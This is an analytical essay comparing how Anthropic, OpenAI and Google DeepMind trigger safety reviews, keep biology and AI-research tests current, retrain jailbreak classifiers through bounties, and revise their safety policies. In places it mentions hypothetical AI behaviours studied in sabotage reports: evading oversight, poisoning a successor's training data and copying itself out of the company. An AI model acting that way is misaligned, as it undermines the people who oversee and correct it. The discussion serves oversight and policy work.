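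Google DeepMind may also respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when the original test was too easy. But it also lets the company cancel its own alerts, so it would help if the company published every such change with the test results behind it.

In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research group GovAI, distinguishes these levels from alerts, which only warn that a model may be approaching a critical level. A tracked level is itself a threshold, and a model that reaches it needs a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards.

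The framework has two tracked levels so far. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that they could seriously undermine human control. The company periodically assesses the risks of models at this second level, including risky uses inside the company. The GovAI commentary supports the new levels but describes their definitions as vague. The framework does not explain where "significant" harm ends and "severe" harm begins, or which tests would show that a model can evade oversight.

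A forecast can also trigger a review before any release or incident, and before anyone has built a dangerous model. OpenAI's 2023 framework describes a hypothetical case in which staff discover a much better way of prompting a model. They now project that a model still in training will reach the Critical level for cyberattacks within six months. They request a fast-track review, and the company stops training until it has safeguards.

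### Incidents

An incident shows a company what a model or an attacker actually did, which no test can show. OpenAI lists a serious incident among the reasons to reassess a model and update its report. It looks for incidents through automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press. Google DeepMind may revise its safety case for a model when monitoring after release reveals new information.

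By then, the harm may have happened. The severe harms in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Companies should find out that their rules are inadequate before an incident like that, so an incident trigger is much more useful if it includes near misses, such as a jailbreak that an outside tester reports before any criminal uses it, or a model that gets around a restriction without doing damage.

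Anthropic's rules do not make an incident a trigger for an off-cycle update. Both triggers depend on a model being more capable or riskier than those Anthropic has already analysed. If an older model were involved in a serious incident, the policy would not oblige Anthropic to publish a new risk analysis before the next Risk Report, although the law might require it to notify the authorities.

### What rivals and attackers can do

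A company's risks can change while its own models stay the same. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, criminals can use that one instead, so strict safeguards on the first company's model prevent less harm.

Companies have come to give this argument more weight. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for weaker protections if society's defences improved, but it explicitly excluded the effect of other companies' language models. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from a rival's model did not make the same risk acceptable from its own. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to a rival, under the conditions described earlier. Google DeepMind may also consider other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, and it may lower its recommended security level if similar models have weaker protection.

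Anthropic's current policy makes three commitments that depend on competitors, and all three call for more caution. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a model. The first two commitments may rarely apply, because they require clear or strong evidence about what competitors are doing, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack this information.

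A rival's release is a good reason for a company to start a review, but not to decide the outcome in advance, because the company has a commercial interest in concluding that circumstances have changed and it can loosen its own rules.

Companies have less of a conflict of interest when they respond to attackers, and more need for speed. Anthropic's first policy included a deadline that depended on the threat. The company would promptly fix any weakness it learned of that could enable a catastrophe, for example in half the time the harm would realistically take to occur. By that standard, if attackers would need eight weeks to exploit a new jailbreak, Anthropic would have four to fix it.

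### When models work inside the company first

Release-based triggers miss the period when only the company's staff are using a model. They may use it for weeks to write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Anthropic acknowledges that internal tools can have fewer restrictions than its products. It also considers AI companies the most likely place for a misaligned model to do lasting damage in the near term, because the model could influence how they train and test the next one.

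Anthropic's 30-day rule covers part of this gap. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination. If staff start using a model on March 2 and the company takes six weeks to make the determination, the analysis is due on May 13, after 72 days of use. Over those 72 days, the time horizon of the best models grows by more than half.

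Google DeepMind's rule applies earlier. If a model has reached one of the levels for AI research or misalignment, the company must approve the remaining risk before staff use the model for high-risk work, such as automating AI research or building internal security systems. The rule works only if the company already knows that the model has reached the level, but the full assessment is required only before the first external release. Google DeepMind typically runs shorter checks after each round of later training, and these may show in time that the model has reached the level.

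OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from models evading oversight. A simple way to close this gap is to require a quick test before staff get access to any new model.

### A schedule with three triggers

Suppose an invented company finishes a full review on day 0. The most capable model in that review has a time horizon of 20 hours. The company adopts three rules:

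- **Date:** it starts another full review within 180 days of finishing the last one.
- **Capability:** every new model takes a two-day automated test before staff can use it. If its time horizon is at least twice that of the best model already reviewed, the company starts a full review at once, and only testers may use the model until it ends.
- **Incident:** if anyone gets past a safeguard against severe harm, the company reviews that safeguard within seven days, whether or not harm resulted.

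In the first scenario, the company finishes training a model on day 40. Two days later the test gives a time horizon of 44 hours, which triggers a full review. The review takes 30 days, and the company releases the model on day 75. In the second scenario, the new model's horizon is only 26 hours, so staff start using it. On day 65, an outside tester reports a jailbreak that gets past the company's filter for biological weapons. No later model reaches 40 hours before day 180.

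| Trigger | Stronger model | New jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | **Day 42** | Does not fire |
| Incident | Does not fire | **Day 65** |
| Date | Day 180, if no full review comes first | Day 180 |

If the company had relied on a release trigger in the first scenario, staff could have used the stronger model for 33 days before the trigger fired. In the second scenario, a company with only the date trigger could have left the jailbreak unexamined for another 115 days.

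The company also needs a rule for how an early review affects the deadline for the next full review. In the first scenario, the full review ends on day 72, so the next one is due 180 days later, by day 252. In the second, the company has checked only one safeguard, so the full review is still due by day 180. If partial checks reset the deadline, a run of small incidents could postpone the full review indefinitely.

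At the current pace, the time horizon doubles well within 180 days, so the capability trigger will usually fire before the date arrives. The date is a backup in case the measurement fails. If models saturate the quick test, for example, the capability trigger never fires, however capable they become. The company would also need a separate test and trigger for biological weapons.

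## Keeping tests and safeguards current between rewrites

A company can start a review on time and still rely on a test that no longer measures anything or a safeguard that isn't running.

### How a test goes out of date

Anthropic's saturated biology tests left it in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". If a model scores below specialists on a virology test, it probably can't guide a beginner through making a virus, so the company can treat the risk as low. But a model that outscores specialists may still be of little use to someone with no lab experience, so a high score doesn't show that the risk is high.

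In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic compared the most capable model it kept under basic protections, Claude Sonnet 4, with the most capable one under stricter protections, Claude Opus 4.6. It gave a different model's result where it had not run a test on one of these two, or where the different model had scored higher.

| Test | Point of comparison | Basic protections | Stricter protections |
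|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Human experts score 22.1% | 39.7% | 48.3% |
| Long virology task 1 | Threshold of 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Long virology task 2 | Threshold of 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Two-day planning trial with human participants | Threshold of 2.8 times the control group's score | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |

The questions with images are saturated, since even the models under basic protections beat the experts. Anthropic now reports those scores only to follow the trend. The long tasks still separate the two groups of models, but the stronger models have passed both thresholds. The planning trial is the only test where the strongest result stayed below the threshold, and that result came from Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6. It saves such trials for weaker models whose level of protection is in doubt, because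 any model at least as capable as Opus 4 gets the stricter protections anyway. This is a sensible way to choose between two sets of protections, but it doesn't measure how much more a newer model would help an attacker.

A score can also change while the model stays the same. For example, if a model solves a task in 20% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, letting it try five times raises the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its tests had not used repeated attempts. It thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models as a result, and it began to track such gaps systematically. The scores on the long virology tasks in the table each come from five attempts.

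### The wet-lab trial

Third, a test can go out of date because it takes longer than the gap between models. Anthropic complained of this in February 2026, citing a laboratory trial that it had supported but did not name. Its description fits *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an eight-week study funded by Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found.

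Between June 26 and August 22, 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

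Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks, not a meaningful difference. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), though this could have been due to chance (P = 0.059). It also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 task steps the researchers tracked.

These results are much weaker evidence of safety than the headline figures suggest. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect for beginners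 using mid-2025 models, but a modest effect remains quite possible.

The participants may also not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more were no better at growing cells, so more practice might not have changed the outcome.

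The effect of AI is much clearer in tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A company would conclude that AI helps beginners a great deal if it relied only on tests like these, but might conclude that AI hardly helps at all if it relied only on the laboratory trial.

One of the researchers behind the trial, writing for METR (2026), counted four new frontier models released while it was running. Participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, but by the time the results appeared on February 18, 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6. Time was a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading sets of biology questions cost, but took four people more than a year of concentrated work.

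The same researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to calibrate the quick tests, which companies would still run on every model. A trial would show what a given quick-test score means in a real laboratory, even if the model in the trial is no longer the newest. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after a release. This assumption fails if the company has published the model's weights, because it can't take them back.

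### When the tests for AI research ran out

Anthropic has had the same trouble with its threshold for automated AI research, which in early 2026 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It judged Opus 4.6 to be below that threshold, but with the same doubts it had recorded for Opus 4.5.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the company based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. These staff know the job better than any benchmark designer does, but they were judging their employer's model, and the sample was so small that another 16 might have answered differently. METR did not find Anthropic's conclusion adequately supported. It published two versions of its review, one of the report as received and one that anticipated Anthropic's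 changes, and recommended the first to readers (METR, 2026).

Under the policy at the time, if a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. The sabotage reports Anthropic promised when it launched Opus 4.5 provide that explanation whether or not a model has crossed the threshold.

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic gives reasons to expect that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous aims, reports that its tests found none, and argues that the model could not have fooled those tests. It adds that the model has little ability to reason in ways people cannot see or to carry out long software tasks. It then examines eight ways a model could do damage, such as poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself outside the company, and rates the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

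This question is more useful in doubtful cases than asking whether a model equals a junior researcher. But the answer still depends partly on what the model cannot do, and that part will weaken as models improve. METR read an unredacted copy of the separate report on Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in some places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). These reports also take time to produce. In an earlier pilot, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk as of early summer and drew mostly on evidence up to August 20, when it finished the draft for reviewers.

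The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's clearest tests of research ability no longer registered improvements. The company said Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into its production systems and that research was significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic kept its rating of this risk, but with less confidence than before, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

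The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies less on tests. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, with AI plausibly accounting for much of the doubling. No model can saturate this kind of measure, but a change of pace takes time to show up, and someone still has to decide how much of it came from AI rather than extra staff or computing power.

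Judgements about novel weapons have become harder too. Anthropic decided that its Mythos 5 model had not reached the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". METR's researcher on the biology trial wrote that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess biological risk, because models now outperform experts on most of them.

### Replacing tests before they fail

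A company needs to build the next test while the current one still works, then run both on the same model for a while. Anthropic reported results on three existing tests and two new ones when it tested Claude Opus 5 on cyberattacks. Without this overlap, nobody can tell whether a score changed because of the model or because of the test. GPT-5's time horizon, for example, changed in January 2026 because of the test.

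The company can decide in advance when to replace a test. For example, it could start building the replacement when its best model solves half the tasks, and stop relying on the old test when a model solves 90%. It also has to keep the reserve tests out of its training data, which is difficult. Anthropic had one of its own models review the August Risk Report, and The Next Web reports that the review criticised the section on misalignment partly because some tests had leaked into training data.

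For each result, the testers should record the number of attempts, the prompts and tools, the computing budget, the staff time, and whether the safeguards were off. They can then rerun an old model with new methods to see how much the methods contribute. Suppose a model scored 40% when it came out, and the same model scores 52% a year later because of better tools. If the threshold for action is 80%, the company has reason to act when a new model scores 68%, because users may find ways to raise its score by another 12 points after release.

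A margin based on such reruns would be easier to defend than the sixfold compute buffer that Anthropic could not establish in 2024. Anthropic accepted at the time that it might need quantitative predictions in future. The rerun method also has a weakness, because past gains from elicitation may predict future gains poorly.

The company should also write down how it will treat an unclear result before it sees one. In the planning trial, the group using Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points, against 25% for the control group. The Opus 4 group's score was therefore between 2.0 and 3.0 times the control score, a range that includes the threshold of 2.8. The group using Sonnet 4 scored 42%, give or take 11 points, which gives a range of 1.2 to 2.1, well below the threshold. (Both ranges ignore the uncertainty in the control group's score.) If the rule had been to treat a threshold as crossed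 unless the whole range was below it, Opus 4 would have received the stricter protections and Sonnet 4 would not. Anthropic made the same decision in May 2025, based on its reading of all the evidence.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold effect. A company could use an estimate like that to decide which trial result would lead it to act. It would need to have the safeguards ready by then, because, as the METR researcher points out, the classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

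### Acting before the tests settle the matter

Anthropic first applied its stricter protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), to Opus 4, when it was "no longer comfortable" ruling out that the model needed them. Besides the weapons classifiers, the protections include security meant to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights, though not sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers.

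Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections before the laboratory trial began, which made the later uncertainty much less dangerous. The trial's result was ambiguous and gave the company no reason to change the protections. If Anthropic had waited for proof, it would have sold several generations of models without them.

Precaution has drawbacks. Filters sometimes block legitimate scientists, and Anthropic partly blames its own doubts for its failure to persuade other companies and governments to act. The approach also depends on safeguards that one company can provide, and Anthropic cites a RAND study that found security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". If a company lacks the protections needed at higher levels, an unclear test result may leave it to choose between stopping and taking the risk.

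### How the filters change

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it expected the effectiveness of its safeguards to shift as attackers and defenders adapted to each other. The plan it had published in 2024 was to collect new jailbreaks from monitoring, incidents, paid outsiders and its own testers, retrain the classifiers on them, and test the new version on the new attacks and realistic use. If it could not retrain a classifier immediately, it would adjust the model's instructions in the meantime.

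By February 2026, Anthropic had repeatedly changed the classifiers to make them harder to get past and cheaper to run. Those aims can conflict, so before a significant change it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty, paying outsiders who break the new version. Participants try to get useful answers to eight harmful biology questions that the classifiers should block. A new jailbreak that works across all such questions earns up to $45,000. On average, more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025. Anthropic can train its classifiers on both successful and failed attempts.

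The company focuses on jailbreaks that work for many questions and don't make the answers worse. It reasons that a beginner would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only once would be of little use. It admits it may be wrong, for instance if someone could get a complete plan in one session and carry it out alone.

In October 2026, Anthropic finished an automated system that tests classifiers faster than bounties do. Anthropic (2026) ran it on the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 combinations. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months, so Anthropic could now, in principle, test a new filter within two days of building it. However, the comparison covers only those eight questions, and Anthropic both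 built the system and judged the results. Attackers with good models of their own may be able to automate the same search.

### What the promises cover

Anthropic promises to keep "equally or more robust measures over time", and for the classifiers the baseline is their first version. This rules out replacing them with something weaker than that version. But the promise covers the strength of the defence, and attackers may improve faster. Anthropic states on its Roadmap that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

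It can also be hard to tell whether a changed set of measures is as robust as the original. Anthropic's 2024 plan had four layers of defence, one of which was slower monitoring of conversations after the fact. By February 2026 the company had lowered this layer's priority because it was not "actionable enough". It had also tightened another part of the system. Since November 2025, people at large organisations who need to use models without the classifiers have had to qualify individually. Previously, a whole organisation could be exempt. One life sciences company may still have up to 10,000 exemptions. Whether the system became stronger or weaker overall depends on how much protection each part provided, which outsiders cannot measure.

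Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with what it has described in a Risk Report or report noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones. It usually does so in the next report, so the public may not hear of a deviation until half a year after it begins. Anthropic must also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists planned improvements with target dates. The company describes these goals as public targets, not hard commitments, and had met two by April 2, 2026. The table tracks four of the February goals to October 19, using their original wording from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

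| Goal | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Launched by April 2; the first phase of one project later slipped from May 15 to September 30 |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29; Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
| Match bounty participants at finding jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Finished on October 6, 2026 |
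| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly done; Anthropic retired the goal on October 19 |

On their own, the two early successes are weak evidence of safety, since a company can always write a report or start a project. The jailbreak goal is more informative because Anthropic had to match or beat other people to meet it.

The goal in the last row concerned Claude's constitution, the company's public statement of how its models should behave. Anthropic had checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the document, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. That may be a sensible way to save effort, but Anthropic designed the check to find inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect, so the result is weaker evidence about problems Claude would overlook.

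Anthropic had also reworded part of this goal in July. It originally planned to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. Now the 90 days start when the company deploys a model trained on the new text, whether internally or externally. If Anthropic rewrote the document on January 1 and deployed the first such model on June 1, the deadline would move from April 1 to August 30. The new wording has a good rationale, because the public text then matches the models in use. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and only a reader who compared the two versions would notice that the deadline could fall months later.

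### When practice drifts from the text

When Anthropic tightened its exemptions in November 2025, its practice became stricter than its written policy, which dated from May. This kind of gap is mostly harmless, although outsiders may not know how good the protections are. It is more dangerous when the policy describes a safeguard that is not working.

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's account of the August Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so there were no records to alert anyone. Anthropic did not discover the gap when it rewrote its entire policy and published its first Risk Report in February 2026.

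Afterwards, Anthropic had a model search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", and wrote that it now considered other unknown problems of this kind more likely.

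The problem was where the classifier was running, so a harder biology test or a better classifier would not have helped. Anthropic has since begun work on one remedy for a related problem. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than the company intends. To check its filters, a company can regularly test every route people use to reach its models with prompts that should be blocked, and raise an alarm if a prompt gets an answer or is missing from the log.

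## Changing the rules: who decides, and how to tell an update from a weakening

When a company's practice no longer matches its written policy, it can change the practice or rewrite the policy. Rewriting the policy is often right, because many early rules turn out to be badly designed. But a company can also rewrite a rule to avoid obeying it, and the announcement may read much the same in either case.

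### The steps of a revision

Someone proposes a change, others in the company look for faults in it, and a person or body with authority approves it. The company then publishes the new text, preferably with a redline (a copy that marks every change from the previous version), and records the changes and the reasons for them in a change log. The table shows who does what under Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

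| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Challenge | Board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group reviews the change and makes a recommendation | Company assesses whether the framework suits the risks and whether it has followed it |
| Approval | Board of directors | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates; the board can reverse the decision | Review by "appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
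| Publication | On or before the day the change takes effect | No deadline | No deadline |
| Record | Change log, with redlines for some versions | Change log with 12 entries for the 2025 version | Six short entries for the April 2026 version, only dates for earlier ones |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body outside Anthropic's management that appoints some of the company's directors. The board must consult the trust about changes to the policy but doesn't need its consent. So the board is the main check on the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who propose changes to the policy and also decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The officer decides how to interpret the policy as well.

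OpenAI's chief executive can both make a release decision and approve a change to the rule that governs it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without waiting for their advice. The company must publish its reasons for important changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The procedure for revising the voluntary Preparedness Framework is less strict, even though OpenAI (2026) describes that framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

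Anthropic keeps the fullest record of the three, but it documents small edits better than large ones. It published redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, its two biggest rewrites. The change log entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, and one of them refers readers to the announcement. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but Anthropic could have listed each old commitment and what happened to it. Williams and Freund had to work much of this out themselves for *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's blog. They found, among other things, that radiological and nuclear risks had disappeared from the policy without explanation.

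### A test for sorting changes

An edit clarifies a rule if it settles which of two reasonable readings the company will use. It tightens the rule if it forbids something the old text allowed or adds a duty, and loosens it if it does the reverse. An edit restructures the rules if it replaces one kind of rule with another, so that nobody can compare them line by line. Readers then have to check whether each old duty still applies. Most versions contain more than one kind of edit, so it is better to classify each edit than the whole version.

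Judging whether a change was justified involves asking whether it tightened or loosened the rules, and also whether the old text would have constrained a decision the company was about to make. A reviewer can check the latter by applying the old text to the models, safeguards and release plans the company had on the day of the change. If the old text would have delayed a release or required a stronger safeguard, the company had a direct interest in changing it.

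If no such decision was pending, a loosening may simply remove a bad rule. If one was, the company would have wanted the change even if its reasons were bad, so those reasons deserve much closer scrutiny. Clarifications need the same scrutiny, because choosing the more convenient of two readings just before a decision has the same effect as loosening the rule. Outsiders rarely know what a company is about to decide, but they can often tell afterwards from its release dates.

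### Anthropic's revisions, one by one

The last column of the table names the decision, if any, that the old text would have constrained.

| Version | Main edits | Kind | Decision affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research; allows more time between tests; widens an escape clause | Tightens and loosens | Timing of the next tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Tightens and loosens | Tests for ASL-4, the level above ASL-3 |
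| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Loosens | ASL-3 activation eight days later |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; adds Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Restructures, loosens and tightens | Handling of the AI research threshold |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Settles the meaning of the new AI research threshold | Clarifies | None known at the time |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gives the Trust more power over external review | Tightens | None known |
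| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the novel-weapons threshold and the rule on off-cycle updates | Depends on the wording | Assessment of Mythos 5 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Lets a Risk Report describe the models as they were up to 30 days earlier | Loosens slightly | The August Risk Report |

One of the most important edits in version 2.0 widened the escape clause. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund show that version 2.0 extended this to any case where a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The change log's long description of the "most notable changes" in version 2.0 omits this one. From October 2024, the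 commitment to pause depended on what rivals did, though many readers still treated it as unconditional.

Version 2.0 also loosened the response to one threshold, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Reaching it would previously have triggered stronger safeguards automatically, but now would only prompt more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic gave a plausible reason, explaining that the old threshold had been a stopgap and that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protections.

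Anthropic described version 2.1 as a set of minor clarifications, but the update also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company built models that needed the level below. Anthropic launched its first model with ASL-3 protections 52 days later, and the old promise would have required it to define the ASL-4 tests by then. Anthropic said it made the change because dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

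Version 2.2 is the clearest case of a company loosening a rule just before it applied. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a very capable government, from the threats it covered. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It activated ASL-3 on May 22. Under the old text, Anthropic would have had to protect the model's weights from theft by a skilled employee before claiming to meet the standard.

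Anthropic reasoned soundly that many people could misuse a model through a jailbreak, while very few employees could steal one. But the same argument was available in October 2024, when the company wrote the standard, so it doesn't explain the timing of the change. The old wording probably would have caused trouble, though. Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on the policy and later led its rewrite, has written that people disagreed about whether the standard covered employees who could steal a model, and that protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

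The clarification in version 3.1 is easier to defend. Version 3.0 set the AI research threshold at two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against the pace of 2018 to 2024. Some readers wondered whether this meant doubling the speed of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. If AI made researchers twice as productive, but a shortage of computing power meant that progress was only 1.4 times as fast, the model would cross the threshold for productivity but not for speed. Anthropic chose speed, which makes the threshold harder to reach but is closer to the original wording. By August it was reporting that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, so the choice may soon matter.

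Version 3.3 revised the novel-weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", a phrase that could describe either a stricter or a looser threshold. Which one it was matters because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 two weeks later, on June 9, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*. Anthropic also made Mythos 5, a version without the strict biological and cyber safeguards, and judged it to be below the revised threshold, but with much less confidence than for earlier models. In a case like this, the company should record in its change log whether the model would have crossed the old threshold.

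The rule on off-cycle updates became looser. Version 3.0 compared a new model only with those in the latest Risk Report. The current version also compares it with models analysed elsewhere, so a new model must be a larger advance to trigger an update.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI added its own escape clause in April 2025. If a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that type of capability, under the four conditions described earlier. In its change log, OpenAI describes this as an effort to "clarify our focus on marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to what other available systems already pose. The sorting test classes it as a loosening, because it lets OpenAI lower its requirements on grounds the framework did not previously allow.

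The timing counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company should write any exception before it needs one. OpenAI stated in the same document that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks, so it was not adding the clause to get a particular model released.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival had done so. This slightly overstates the change, because the old limit applied to a model's risk with its safeguards in place. OpenAI's test is now whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which may be a better test but is harder for outsiders to check.

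Requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival prevents some of the damage such a clause could do. Suppose safeguards run on a scale from 0 to 10. OpenAI is at 8, and a careless company releases a similar model at 3. The clause would let OpenAI drop to 4. If another company has the same clause and cites OpenAI to justify weakening its safeguards, it has to stay above 4, so the two can't drive each other down. But both can cite the careless company and settle just above 3.

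OpenAI must also find that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The more dangerous the rival's release, the easier that condition is to meet. OpenAI makes this assessment itself, but it must announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind may consider rivals' weaker safeguards when it assesses a model, and its framework doesn't require it to tell the public when doing so changes its conclusion.

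Anthropic has the most demanding procedure. Since version 3.0 of its policy, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The report must then also compare rivals' models and safeguards with Anthropic's and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison played a "major role".

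OpenAI's clause may not last in its current form. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the whole framework.

### What version 3.0 removed and what replaced it

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. A later version called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this language.

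Anthropic replaced the single set of rules with two lists, one of its own plans and one of its recommendations for the industry. For models that could help expert teams make novel biological or chemical weapons, it recommends industry-wide security roughly at RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop governments from stealing a model. For its own models, it promises protections that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover more uses. ASL-3 is not meant to stop the most capable state attackers.

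Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Previously, Anthropic committed to strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it commits to weaker ones and will raise them if rivals have strong protections or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in use, and it took on new duties to publish Risk Reports and a Roadmap.

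One way to tell an update from a weakening is to check whether the old text constrained a pending decision. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic repeated its doubts about whether its models were still below the old threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic probably gained little from this change alone, since its sabotage reports already covered much of what the old threshold would have required.

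The pause commitment mattered much more. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security they required ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Anthropic changed the policy before it forced either outcome.

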